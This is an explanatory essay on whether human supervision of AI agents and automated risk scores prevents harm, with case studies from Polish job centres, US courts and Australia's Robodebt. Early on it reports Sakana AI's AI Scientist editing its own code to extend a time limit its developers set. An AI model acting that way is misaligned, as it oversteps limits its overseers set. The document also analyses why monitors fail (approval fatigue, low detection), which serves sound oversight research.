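# Human oversight of AI agents: whether supervisors stay in control and whether supervision prevents broad harm

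## What supervising an AI agent involves, and two claims against relying on it

An AI agent is software that takes a goal from a person, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan using tools such as a web browser, a command line or a payment account. People use agents to write and run code, search the web, edit documents and analyse files. An agent can also delete the wrong file, make an unauthorised payment or publish private data. Developers, companies and lawmakers have largely settled on human supervision as the safeguard against such harm. When OpenAI gave ChatGPT an "agent mode" in 2025, it told users they were always in control because the system would ask permission before any consequential action. The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk systems.

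There are two reasons to doubt that human supervision is a reliable safeguard. First, the supervisor may not notice a problem, or may notice it but be unable to stop it. Second, some harm to a market, an institution or a population does not come from any single bad decision, so a supervisor who checks decisions one at a time will not find it. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the other.

### From a goal to a result

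Suppose an office manager tells an agent to reorder printer paper from the cheapest supplier. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer for the research institute Data & Society, describes how an agent handles such a request. A large language model interprets the request and breaks it into steps: find suppliers, compare prices, fill in the order, and pay. A layer of software around the model executes the steps, using whatever tools, stored memory and outside services it can reach. If a page fails to load or a price has changed, the model revises the plan and continues. The manager gets a result, and a log of the actions that led to it is stored somewhere in the system.

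The manager never said whether delivery charges count towards "cheapest", or whether an unknown supplier will do, so the agent decided. Passi and Singh therefore distinguish delegated action from delegated discretion, because the user hands over both the job and the judgement about how to do it. The agent can go wrong when it turns the goal into a plan, and again when it turns the plan into actions. One of their examples is the AI Scientist, which the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments exceeded the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have tried to shorten the runtime.

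A language model on its own only produces text. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, call the software around it the harness, and they treat an agent as the combination of the model, the harness, the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates authority to it. The harness includes memory, tool lists, login credentials and approval prompts. Much of what makes an agent easy or hard to supervise therefore has little to do with the model's ability. For example, a mediocre model with the company's bank login needs closer supervision than a brilliant one that can only make suggestions.

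### Where a person can enter

The manager's first chance to intervene is before the agent starts. The manager can cap the spending, name three permitted suppliers, restrict which folders the agent may open, or ask to see the plan first. Passi and Singh call this steering. It prevents problems rather than correcting them later, but the user has to foresee what might go wrong. The agent fills any gaps the user leaves in the instructions, while spelling out everything means doing much of the work the agent was meant to do.

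A person can also approve single actions before the agent takes them, an arrangement known as human in the loop. With a human on the loop, the agent acts unless a person who is watching steps in. If the supervisor falls asleep, the agent halts in the first arrangement but carries on unchecked in the second. Requiring approval is therefore safer on paper, but people can approve requests without reading them, and they tend to after many routine ones. The literature calls this approval fatigue.

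The last opportunity to supervise comes when the work is done, but there can be a lot to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two birthplaces of American presidents lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and checking how they reached their answer would have meant reading 7,230 words. Reviewing the work afterwards also can't recall a payment or an email, though it can prevent the same mistake from happening again.

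In practice, deployers (the organisations that put a system to use) mix these methods. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) starts from the premise that nobody can approve every action in a long chain. It recommends approval at chosen checkpoints, monitoring in between, review in batches and help from other AI systems, with the closest attention to actions that are risky or hard to reverse. Agents with a good record are supervised less closely. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider a human in the loop important where a wrong decision does serious harm, as in finance, healthcare or policing, but say it is often impractical, because some decisions come too fast for a person to take part and human error can compound the machine's.

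### What the supervisor needs

Putting a person somewhere in this process is easy. Saying when the person makes a difference has taken philosophers, psychologists and lawyers rather more effort. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, begin from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be the reduction of risk. A supervisor is effective, on their definition, if and only if four conditions hold:

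- Causal power: the supervisor can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives none.
- Epistemic access: the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and which intervention would help. Perfect knowledge is unnecessary.
- Self-control: the supervisor can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Somebody who oversees a fleet of self-driving cars, in a job so dull that any normal mind would wander, lacks it.
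- Fitting intentions: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could have the power, the knowledge and the self-control, and use them to push down applicants of colour.

All of this comes in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much is enough in a given setting. They also point out that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible for an outcome. An organisation that gives its supervisor no information and no real options therefore has no grounds for blaming that person. People in this position seem to sense this. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment involving a drone crash, in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. These findings concern feelings about responsibility and don't measure how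 well anyone supervised.

An older account comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) observe that a soldier who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but controls very little. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a later paper on their framework, applies the same concern to systems whose pace and scale no human can match. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven replace the test of whether a human is in the loop with two necessary conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing.

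Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. If those reasons or facts had been different, the system would have behaved differently. One example of failure is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very well on its photographs. It was detecting snow, because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A system can give right answers for a long time while tracking the wrong thing, and someone who checks only the answers will not find out.

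Tracing means that one can follow an outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation. A drunk driver may have no control at the moment of the crash and still be responsible for the decision to drink. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, quotes the formal definition, which requires the system's actions to be traceable to a "proper moral understanding" on the part of someone who designs or uses it, so naming a responsible person on paper is not enough.

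Passi and Singh list four components of supervision, with a working user in mind: knowledge of what the agent can and cannot do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. Adding a pause button is easier than building a usable account of what the agent has been doing, and they say most of the products they have observed offer intervention and sometimes control but neglect knowledge and observation.

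| The supervisor's need | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information and skill | Epistemic access | Knowledge, observation | Tracing (someone understands the system) |
| Means and authority to change the outcome | Causal power | Control, intervention | Tracking (the system responds to human reasons) |
| Time and attention | Self-control; time pressure weakens the other conditions | Timely intervention | No separate condition |
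| Motive | Fitting intentions | No separate component | No separate condition |

The three lists match only roughly. Tracking and tracing test a whole arrangement of machines, designers and operators, which could pass through the reasons of a legislator or an engineer even if the operator's own reasons counted for little. The other two lists concern the person at the screen. But all three require both understanding and an effective means of control, so mere presence is not enough. Only Sterz and colleagues list motive separately. Its absence from the other two lists seems a real gap, since a reviewer whose bonus depends on output has an incentive not to look hard. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) builds on the four conditions and proposes designing the job to improve motive, because people who find their task meaningful are more likely to want to do it well. Meaningful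 oversight, then, is oversight by a person who has the information, skill, time, authority and motive to change the outcome.

### What automation does to the person who watches it

A supervisor who starts with all of these may still lose some of them on the job. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion and overlook evidence against it. Sterz and colleagues describe it as most likely when the system is good, because it is then rational to focus on something else. If nothing bad happens for a while, the habit becomes what psychologists have called learned carelessness. People sometimes make the opposite error of trusting a system too little, or themselves too much, and overriding accurate outputs.

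The classic argument about skill comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which discusses process plants and flight decks where a computer runs normal operation and a human takes over when something goes wrong. Taking over needs practice, which an operator who has spent months watching the automatic system has not had. "A formerly experienced operator" may therefore now be an inexperienced one, just when a malfunction calls for more skill than usual. Operators also lose knowledge, because people retrieve well only what they use often. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but a supervisor called in by an alarm has no time to do this. She feared that the automated plants of her day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never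 acquire.

Bainbridge is more pessimistic about monitoring. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the company installed the computer because it decides better and faster than the operator, then checking its decisions in real time is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

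Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think nearly all of this carries over to agents, and summarize their view as "oversight degrades the overseer". They add a mechanism that Bainbridge's plants did not have. Developers often train and evaluate agents on signals of user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training can reward confident, skimmable summaries, which make the next user's review even shallower. They present this feedback loop as a possibility, and part of their evidence for lost skill is indirect, such as programmers' own complaints of tedium and an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with a language model. The half-hour limit on vigilance doesn't transfer neatly, because it concerns watching a screen where nothing happens, while an agent's log gives the supervisor too much to read. The loss of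 practice and context carries over better, because it depends only on the supervisor no longer doing the work.

One reply is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise a step in a plan already under way. The distinction is fair, but it doesn't show that adaptation is impossible. They themselves assume people can adapt when they propose breaks, rotation between tasks, regular work without AI, and having reviewers record their own view before they see the machine's output.

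### The capacity claim

These observations support the first of the two claims against relying on supervision. The capacity claim is that people who supervise agents often cannot catch or stop the failures that matter. Written out as an argument:

1. A supervisor prevents a harmful action only by noticing it, acting before the damage is done and having the authority to stop it.
2. Agents produce more actions, and produce them faster, than a person can examine with care, and a faulty action often looks like a sound one.
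3. Long supervision of a mostly reliable system weakens the attention and skill that noticing requires.
4. Organisations often assign the task of supervision without the time or authority to carry it out.
5. Therefore supervisors will often fail to prevent harm that their presence was supposed to prevent.

The first premise is close to a definition. The others are empirical, and they will be true of some workplaces and false of others. The premise also has a consequence that people tend to underrate, which is that the three requirements multiply:

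share of harm stopped = detection rate × chance of acting in time × chance of having the authority to act

Each of these probabilities assumes that the supervisor has succeeded at the previous step. In a hypothetical example, a company's agent performs 1,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful. The supervisor notices half of the harmful actions, acts in time in 80% of the cases noticed, and has the authority to intervene in 90% of those. The supervisor therefore stops 36% of the harmful actions (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36), or between three and four a day. More than six a day go through, even though two of the three rates are at least 80%. To stop 90% of the harmful actions, the supervisor would need a rate of about 97% at every step.

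By the same arithmetic, the company would gain more by spending on detection than on authority. Full authority would raise the share only from 36% to 40%, while raising detection from 50% to 90% would bring it to 65%. But detection takes a lot of time. If one person examines all 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day, each gets less than 29 seconds. And if the supervisor wrongly suspects just 5% of the 990 harmless actions, there will be about 50 false alarms a day and 5 real catches, so about ten out of eleven interruptions will be unnecessary. A supervisor in that position could easily get used to clicking "approve".

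The formula counts all harmful actions equally, so a supervisor who catches nine clumsy emails but misses the deletion of a database scores well even though the database is lost. The chance of acting in time also depends partly on how the agent is designed. A supervisor has days to recover files that the agent moves to a recycling bin, but no time if the agent erases them. This is a good reason to concentrate approval on actions that cannot be undone, as the Singapore document recommends.

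A better agent can make the company safer even if it also makes the supervisor less attentive, as Bainbridge's irony suggests. Suppose the better agent takes only 2 harmful actions a day, and the supervisor now notices just 10% of them. Supervision stops roughly one harmful action a week, but fewer than two a day get through, compared with more than six before. The company can no longer credit the supervisor for its safety, though, and if the remaining failures are the rare and grave ones, it has nobody in a position to deal with them.

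Finally, someone has to know the detection rate, which can't be calculated from the approval log because the log doesn't identify the errors a supervisor missed. A planted-error test can estimate the rate by inserting known errors into the agent's output and counting how many the supervisor catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this test but warn that it is also a form of workplace surveillance.

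### The scope claim

Now suppose the company solves all of that. Its supervisors are alert, expert, unhurried and free to stop anything. The scope claim is that even a flawless supervisor of single actions would miss harm that arises from many acceptable actions together. The argument runs:

1. A supervisor of single actions judges each one by a standard, usually the interests and rules of the organisation that deploys the agent.
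2. An action can meet that standard and still put a cost on outsiders, which economists call an externality.
3. When many organisations take such actions, the costs can add up to broad harm, that is, damage to a market, an institution or a population.
4. A supervisor who applies the standard correctly approves every one of these actions.
5. Therefore perfect supervision of single actions does not prevent this kind of harm.

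In another example with illustrative numbers, 10,000 firms each have an agent that proposes the same sort of action. Each action earns the firm €1,000 and costs outsiders €1,500, spread over a million residents, or about a seventh of a cent each. A careful reviewer at each firm confirms that the proposal is lawful, accurate and profitable and approves it, which is correct by the firm's standard. Together the firms gain €10 million and the residents lose €15 million, or €15 apiece, so society is €5 million worse off. Raising the detection rate to 100% in the formula for the capacity claim would not improve this outcome, because there were no errors to detect.

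A firm could tell its reviewers to count the outside cost, and they would then refuse approval. But a firm that does this alone gives up €1,000 to spare each resident a seventh of a cent, while 9,999 competitors carry on. Its reviewers may also have no way of knowing what the other firms are doing. A rule or charge that applies to every firm would work, as would an authority that watches the total. If each firm had to pay the €1,500, none would go ahead, and the reviewers would need no extra skill. The scope claim is not an objection to these measures, which are forms of human control that an approval prompt doesn't provide.

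Scholars of oversight have allowed for this problem but have not emphasized it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that a system under meaningful human control can still pursue bad goals, and that their tracking condition does not settle whose reasons the system should track. In the example, each agent tracks its firm's reasons well. Zhu and Cai distinguish the people who bear the consequences from the person or institution that delegates the task, because those people may never have delegated or operated anything. They conclude that affected people need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

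The scope claim is not specific to AI, since factories polluted rivers long before AI agents existed. Whether agents increase such harm, for example by making small profitable actions very easy to take, is an empirical question. The claim does show that a human's approval of each action does not answer a complaint about the total harm.

Either claim can be true when the other is false. If the office manager's agent wipes the shared drive while the manager is at lunch, supervision has failed because the manager lacked the capacity to supervise, but the harm stays inside the office. The 10,000 firms do broad harm even though their reviewers are flawless. Better training, slower agents and clearer logs would help only the office, and a tax would help only the residents.

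### What can be said for supervision

Supervision can be useful even if both claims are true. In the first example, the supervisor stops 36% of the harmful actions, and if those are wire transfers, that may save many times what the supervisor costs. Sterz and colleagues call the research record mixed. In some studies, operators did catch automated systems' errors, and there is evidence that people spot errors better if they saw some during training. Dividing the work between person and machine can also help. In one method Sterz and colleagues describe, the machine proposes a set of answers that has at least a chosen probability of containing the right one. If the set has one answer, the machine proceeds, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks, limiting the person's choice this way made the joint decisions more accurate.

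Live supervision can also catch failures that testing can't. As Mitchell and colleagues point out, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions open to a flexible agent, so some failures will appear only in use. A person supervising the agent may recognise that a case is odd even when no rule covers it.

Supervision can also make someone responsible for a decision. A named supervisor with real authority has to explain the decision, and the person affected can appeal to them. A rejected applicant, for example, can argue with an official but not with a score. This benefit doesn't require supervisors to catch most errors themselves, because the affected person can point them out, but it does require authority. Passi and Singh, drawing partly on fieldwork in a biology laboratory, warn that supervisors without it become "moral crumple zones", people who absorb the blame for failures that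 others shaped.

### How to compare the cases

The two claims have to be tested on actual arrangements, and those differ a great deal. Risk scores, rent-setting software and automated trading are older than today's agents and mostly do one narrow thing, but their results are on record, which is more than one can say for most agents. Five measures apply to all of them:

1. Detection: what share of wrong or harmful actions did the supervisors notice? Where nobody measured it, the frequency of overrides (decisions to depart from what the system recommends or is about to do) is a weak substitute, since people also override good advice.
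2. Time: how long did the supervisor have between the first sign of trouble and damage that nobody could undo?
3. Authority and motive: could the supervisor stop the system, and did the employer reward or punish doing so?
4. The standard of review: would a perfect reviewer, applying the standard actually in force, have counted the harmful action as an error?
5. The bearers of the harm: did it fall on the people who made the decision or on outsiders, and did outsiders have anyone to complain to?

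Evidence that supervisors miss problems, lack the time or authority to act, or have little motive to do so supports the capacity claim. The scope claim depends on the standard of review and on who bears the harm, and a case supports it only if even a perfect reviewer would not have prevented the harm.

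## Officials who review automated risk scores

Public officials were supervising software long before AI agents existed. Job centres, child-protection hotlines and criminal courts use programs that turn a person's records into a score, which an official reviews before deciding what happens to that person. This is close to the simplest form of keeping a human in the loop. It should be easier than supervising an agent, which may have taken dozens of steps before anyone looks. Some of these programs ran for years, so researchers could count how often officials departed from the scores and check what happened next.

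### Poland's profiles of the unemployed

AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* describes a scoring system that the Polish government introduced in 2014 at its job centres, which could not afford to help everyone who registered. Registration supplied eight pieces of data, including age, gender, disability and time out of work. A clerk then interviewed the person and matched each answer to an option on a list. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options. The program calculated a score from 24 data points in total and assigned the person one of three profiles.

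People in the first profile had good qualifications and supposedly needed little attention. Those in the second could apply for most kinds of support. Those in the third had serious difficulties such as chronic illness or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them very little. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the program put 2% of unemployed people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

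Clerks had the final say, but early figures suggest that they changed the profile in just under 1 in 100 cases. Later research put the rate below 4%. According to AlgorithmWatch, clerks rarely made changes mainly because they had no time to think about the decision, but also because they feared trouble with their supervisors if someone questioned it later. The software further discouraged changes because clerks had to give a justification only when they disagreed with the profile.

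Job centres didn't think the program was nearly always right, which could otherwise explain the low override rate. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Some clerks also adjusted the answers they typed in until the program produced the profile they wanted, which appears in the statistics as agreement. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish scheme, criticises earlier research for concentrating on the mental limits that make people rely too much on machines. It identifies policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology as other influences on the clerks. An employer can fix lack of time and fear of a supervisor, but automation bias would be harder to train away.

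But even with time and courage, clerks could only have moved individual people to better profiles. They had no say in how much help was available overall or in what the formula counted against people. Ministry officials had tuned the formula on pilot data to put about 20% of people in the first profile, 60% in the second and 20% in the third, and they later changed the target to 15%, 70% and 15%. They kept the formula secret. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* argues that the scheme thereby replaced target groups defined by law with selection rules that unknown experts had hidden in an algorithm.

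The scheme ended because outsiders challenged it. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, went to court and obtained the questions and scoring rules. The state audit office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, because single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to the third profile. Unemployed people had no right to challenge their profile or learn how the program had calculated it. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner took the matter to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament, not the government, should have specified what data the tool could use. The government then decided to abolish profiling by December 2019. The winning argument was about which body had made the rules, so it would have held even if the clerks had reviewed every profile perfectly.

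### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Officials did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, and we know this because of a software fault. Screeners at the county's child-welfare hotline decide whether a call about possible abuse or neglect warrants an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a program that scores each case from 1 to 20 using the family's records, including past contact with child welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health services. The program uses two models, one to predict whether a child will be placed outside the home and the other to predict whether someone will call about the child again. The screener sees the highest score either model gives any child in the case. If the placement score is 18 or more, the program labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

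For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so the program could score a family with a long history as if it had none. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used this fault as a natural experiment, since introducing such errors deliberately would have been unethical. They calculated the correct score for each call, compared it with the score shown to the screener, and looked at what the screener did. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate and calls about families already under investigation, leaving 11,802.

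The screeners took the program's scores into account but did not follow them blindly. Among calls whose correct score would have earned the mandatory label, they sent 58% for investigation before the program was introduced and 71% afterwards. They investigated 66% of all calls that carried the label, and 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, which they mostly missed except at the top of the scale. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest.

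A score counts as "wrong" here if it differs from what the working program would have shown, but the working program could also be wrong about the child. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore also checked what happened after the investigators' visits. In the same 11 to 15 band, investigators opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests the screeners had found families who needed help.

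They could do this because they still had the call itself and could open the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They also had time to look, and they knew how to read the raw records because they had learned to screen calls before there was a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues wonder whether screeners hired after the launch would do as well. Bainbridge had the same worry about the next generation of plant operators.

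The screeners seem to have made sensible decisions on individual calls without realising that the program was broken, so I would not say they detected the fault. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have noticed it if the program had displayed the data behind each score, but that they might then have trusted the display and stopped opening the files. A wrong label still led to an investigation 57% of the time, although some of those calls may have deserved one for other reasons.

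*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether children are safer when human screeners also have a risk score, which the previous study could not show. In this randomised trial of a similar tool in Colorado, teams of about six social workers discussed 4,681 reports and could choose to consult a risk score for a random subset. Among children whose teams had access to the score, hospital treatment for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, although the teams investigated no more families than before. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and income halved.

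The teams did not achieve this by investigating more children with high scores. Notes from their meetings suggest that the score saved them from piecing together a family's history, so they paid more attention to the new allegation and to who had custody. They could also pick out children with high scores who would come to little harm. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did at least as well as the algorithm would have done alone, even on assumptions favourable to the algorithm, but the estimate is imprecise because no group in the trial left the decision to the algorithm. The conditions were also unusually good because the workers had helped to design the tool, knew what it left out and were free to ignore it.

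### Judges and their reasons for overriding

Judges have more authority than clerks or hotline screeners, and they are not asked to defer to a computer. In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges scores that predicted whether a convicted person would offend again. For nonviolent offenders, a low score came with a recommendation to divert them from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared offenders just on either side of the cut-off, who were nearly identical apart from the recommendation. Those who barely qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The recommendation therefore influenced sentencing, but judges diverted fewer than half of the people who received it.

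Whether the overrides improved sentencing depends on what the sentence is for. The tool gave young people high scores because they reoffend more, but judges traditionally treat youth as a reason for leniency because they consider the young less to blame. The tool raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and would have raised it by 15 points if judges had followed every recommendation. Many of these overrides were mistakes if the goal is to prevent crime, but they were correct by the judges' own standard, and a more attentive judge would have made the same ones.

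Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time. The version of their paper published in 2024 also reports no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. They found no effect on racial disparities statewide, but in the courts that responded most to the scores, sentences for Black defendants rose relative to those for white defendants. Judges contributed to this gap both by following the tool, because Black defendants had higher scores on average, and by overriding it, because they were more likely to be lenient to a white defendant with a high score than to a Black defendant with the same score.

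Kentucky provides clearer evidence about judges' motives. Its judges decide before trial whether a defendant must pay bail to go home. In 2011 they received a risk label based on a 24-point scale, with up to 5 points labeled low, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high. In the months before June of that year, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of them. The legislature then passed a law recommending no money bail for both groups, while the scores were calculated as before.

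Albright, an economist, used the change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction. Judges were now advised to be lenient with defendants who scored 13 points but received no advice about those who scored 14. Lenient decisions rose by 50% for defendants just below the cutoff and did not change for those just above it. Albright's interpretation, as McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*, is that after 2011 judges could share the blame for a bad release with the legislature, which made releasing people less risky for them. Mistaken releases become visible when the defendant commits a crime, whereas nobody finds out if a jailed defendant would have behaved well.

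Even so, judges often overrode the recommendations. American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* calculates that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed them, but it rose by only 4, from 63% to 67%. This rate includes people who paid their bail, so it is higher than the share released without bail. The overrides also differed by race. Albright found that lenient recommendations widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges read "moderate risk" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black defendants. The recommendation was the same for both, so this part of the gap came from human discretion, which oversight rules are supposed to protect.

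### What "worse than the better of the two" means

These cases point in different directions, and one could find more for either side. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled over 300 measured effects from more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI performed worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). This deficit is fairly small, but it counts against the expectation that the person will make the machine safer.

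This finding is consistent with AI improving people's decisions. Suppose an official judges 70 of 100 cases correctly, a program judges 90 correctly, and the official gets 85 right when reviewing the program's output. The official gets 15 more cases right with the program's help, but the program alone would have got 5 more right than that. The official might, for example, have corrected 3 of the program's 10 errors and overturned 8 of its correct answers. An auditor who looked only at the override rate would see 11 overrides in 100 cases and might well think the review was working.

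Vaccaro and colleagues found that combining people with AI improved performance when the people alone were better than the AI alone, and worsened it when the AI was better. That fits the hotline, where screeners had information that the faulty program lacked. But organisations often buy a system because it outperforms their staff, then ask the same staff to correct it, and the finding suggests that this could make decisions worse. An average over all decisions also doesn't show whether reviewers catch rare disasters, and catching one might justify many small mistakes.

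### Discriminatory advice

Discrimination is one of the harms officials are most often expected to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people catch it, using about 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either a program designed to be fair or an ordinary one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever program gave it.

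The participants often disagreed with the program, but their disagreement did not remove the bias. The fair program reduced gender bias in the final decisions, but not nationality bias. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that some lacked the motive, as well as the means, to correct the program. EU Policy Lab (2025), writing about the same study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

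HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment that shows why reviewing automated advice is hard. Participants chose three of five job candidates to interview, first without AI and then with simulated AI advice that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and names or affiliations signalled their race. The participants' choices mirrored the bias of the advice.

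But any three of the four qualified candidates made a defensible shortlist. A reviewer who checked one shortlist for errors would have had no reason to reject it, and the discrimination would show up only if someone counted across many shortlists. This is a small example of the scope claim, except that a single employer could do the counting. Laboratory studies can exaggerate the problem, since participants have no colleagues to consult and no applicants who can complain. They can also understate it, because real reviewers get tired and have a backlog.

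### Green's case against oversight policies

Governments have mostly responded to worries about algorithms by requiring a human somewhere in the process. Green (2022) surveyed 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some insist that officials keep their discretion, and some demand that human involvement be meaningful. His argument runs roughly as follows:

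1. The policies assume that officials can notice and correct an algorithm's faults.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The policies therefore leave most of the harm in place.
4. Because an official appears to be in control, agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise look unacceptable.
5. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can point to the official.

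The fourth step goes beyond the complaint that safeguards are weak. If Green is right, a useless overseer can be worse than none, because the agency might not have dared to adopt the system without one. Poland seems to fit, since the ministry could describe profiling as advice to clerks even though they accepted nearly all of it. But it is much harder to show that an agency would have given up the system without an overseer, and Poland's ministry might have gone ahead anyway.

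An official who takes the blame in this way is one of the "moral crumple zones" that Passi and Singh warn about. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the term after the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology and its makers. Who takes the blame seems to depend on who has the power to pass it on. A Polish clerk with a few minutes per interview and a secret formula could well have been blamed in this way, whereas in Kentucky the official recommendation gave judges some protection from blame.

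Green proposes moving the main check from the individual official to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and show empirically that any human oversight it relies on works. The public or its representatives would then have to review and approve this justification before the agency could adopt the algorithm.

One objection to Green's argument is that its second step is too strong. The Allegheny screeners corrected wrong scores, and the Colorado teams did better with a score they could overrule. Green can accept both results because he calls for this kind of evidence, but they count against treating human oversight as hopeless in general. In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) takes a position close to Green's, arguing for using human overseers only where someone has proved that they prevent harm in the case at hand.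 An article in The Parliament Magazine makes a similar argument for mandatory tests of oversight. It acknowledges that people sometimes catch errors, but describes an experiment in which participants did not learn to disregard bad recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of the algorithm.

Evidence gathered before adoption may also become outdated. Screeners who do well in a pilot may do worse after five years, or their successors may never learn to work without the score. Approval would have to expire or depend on repeated tests.

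I am more troubled by a third objection, that institutions can also rubber-stamp algorithms. Poland ran a pilot in 24 job centres and its parliament passed a law on profiling, but the law did not contain the formula, and the ministry changed the target shares after the law took effect. Parliament's approval would have meant more if its members had known what they were approving. Green's proposal needs to require disclosure and a new review whenever the agency changes the system. Otherwise, institutional approval could shield bad algorithms from blame better than a clerk's review could.

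### Robodebt

The Australian government used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt between 2015 and 2019 to recover supposed welfare overpayments. The scheme relied on data matching and bad arithmetic, not AI. Welfare payments depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office mostly knew what employers had paid over a year or some other long period. When the tax and welfare records disagreed, the government asked the recipient to explain. If the recipient did not reply or could not find old payslips, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and recalculated the benefit, a method called income averaging.

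For example, someone might work for half the year, earning A$2,000 a fortnight, and be unemployed for the other half. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200. The person claims it only while out of work and reports everything correctly.

| Per fortnight | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
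| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit received | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$100 |

On the averaged figures, the person seems to have been overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights, and gets a demand for A$5,200 despite owing nothing. Averaging is accurate for someone with a steady income, but people who claim benefits for part of a year generally don't have one.

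Before the scheme, government staff investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year and could ask employers for missing details. At its height, the automated system sent about 20,000 notices a week. When the Federal Court of Australia approved a class action settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.76 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected roughly A$751 million of this.

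A careful reviewer of single cases could have caught many of the errors. Payslips or bank statements would have shown that the person in the example had no income while claiming. Even without them, a reviewer who knew the law could have rejected the demand, because an average is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Robodebt is a poor example of the scope claim in its pure form, because the debts were unacceptable individually and the harm fell on the people the decisions concerned rather than on outsiders.

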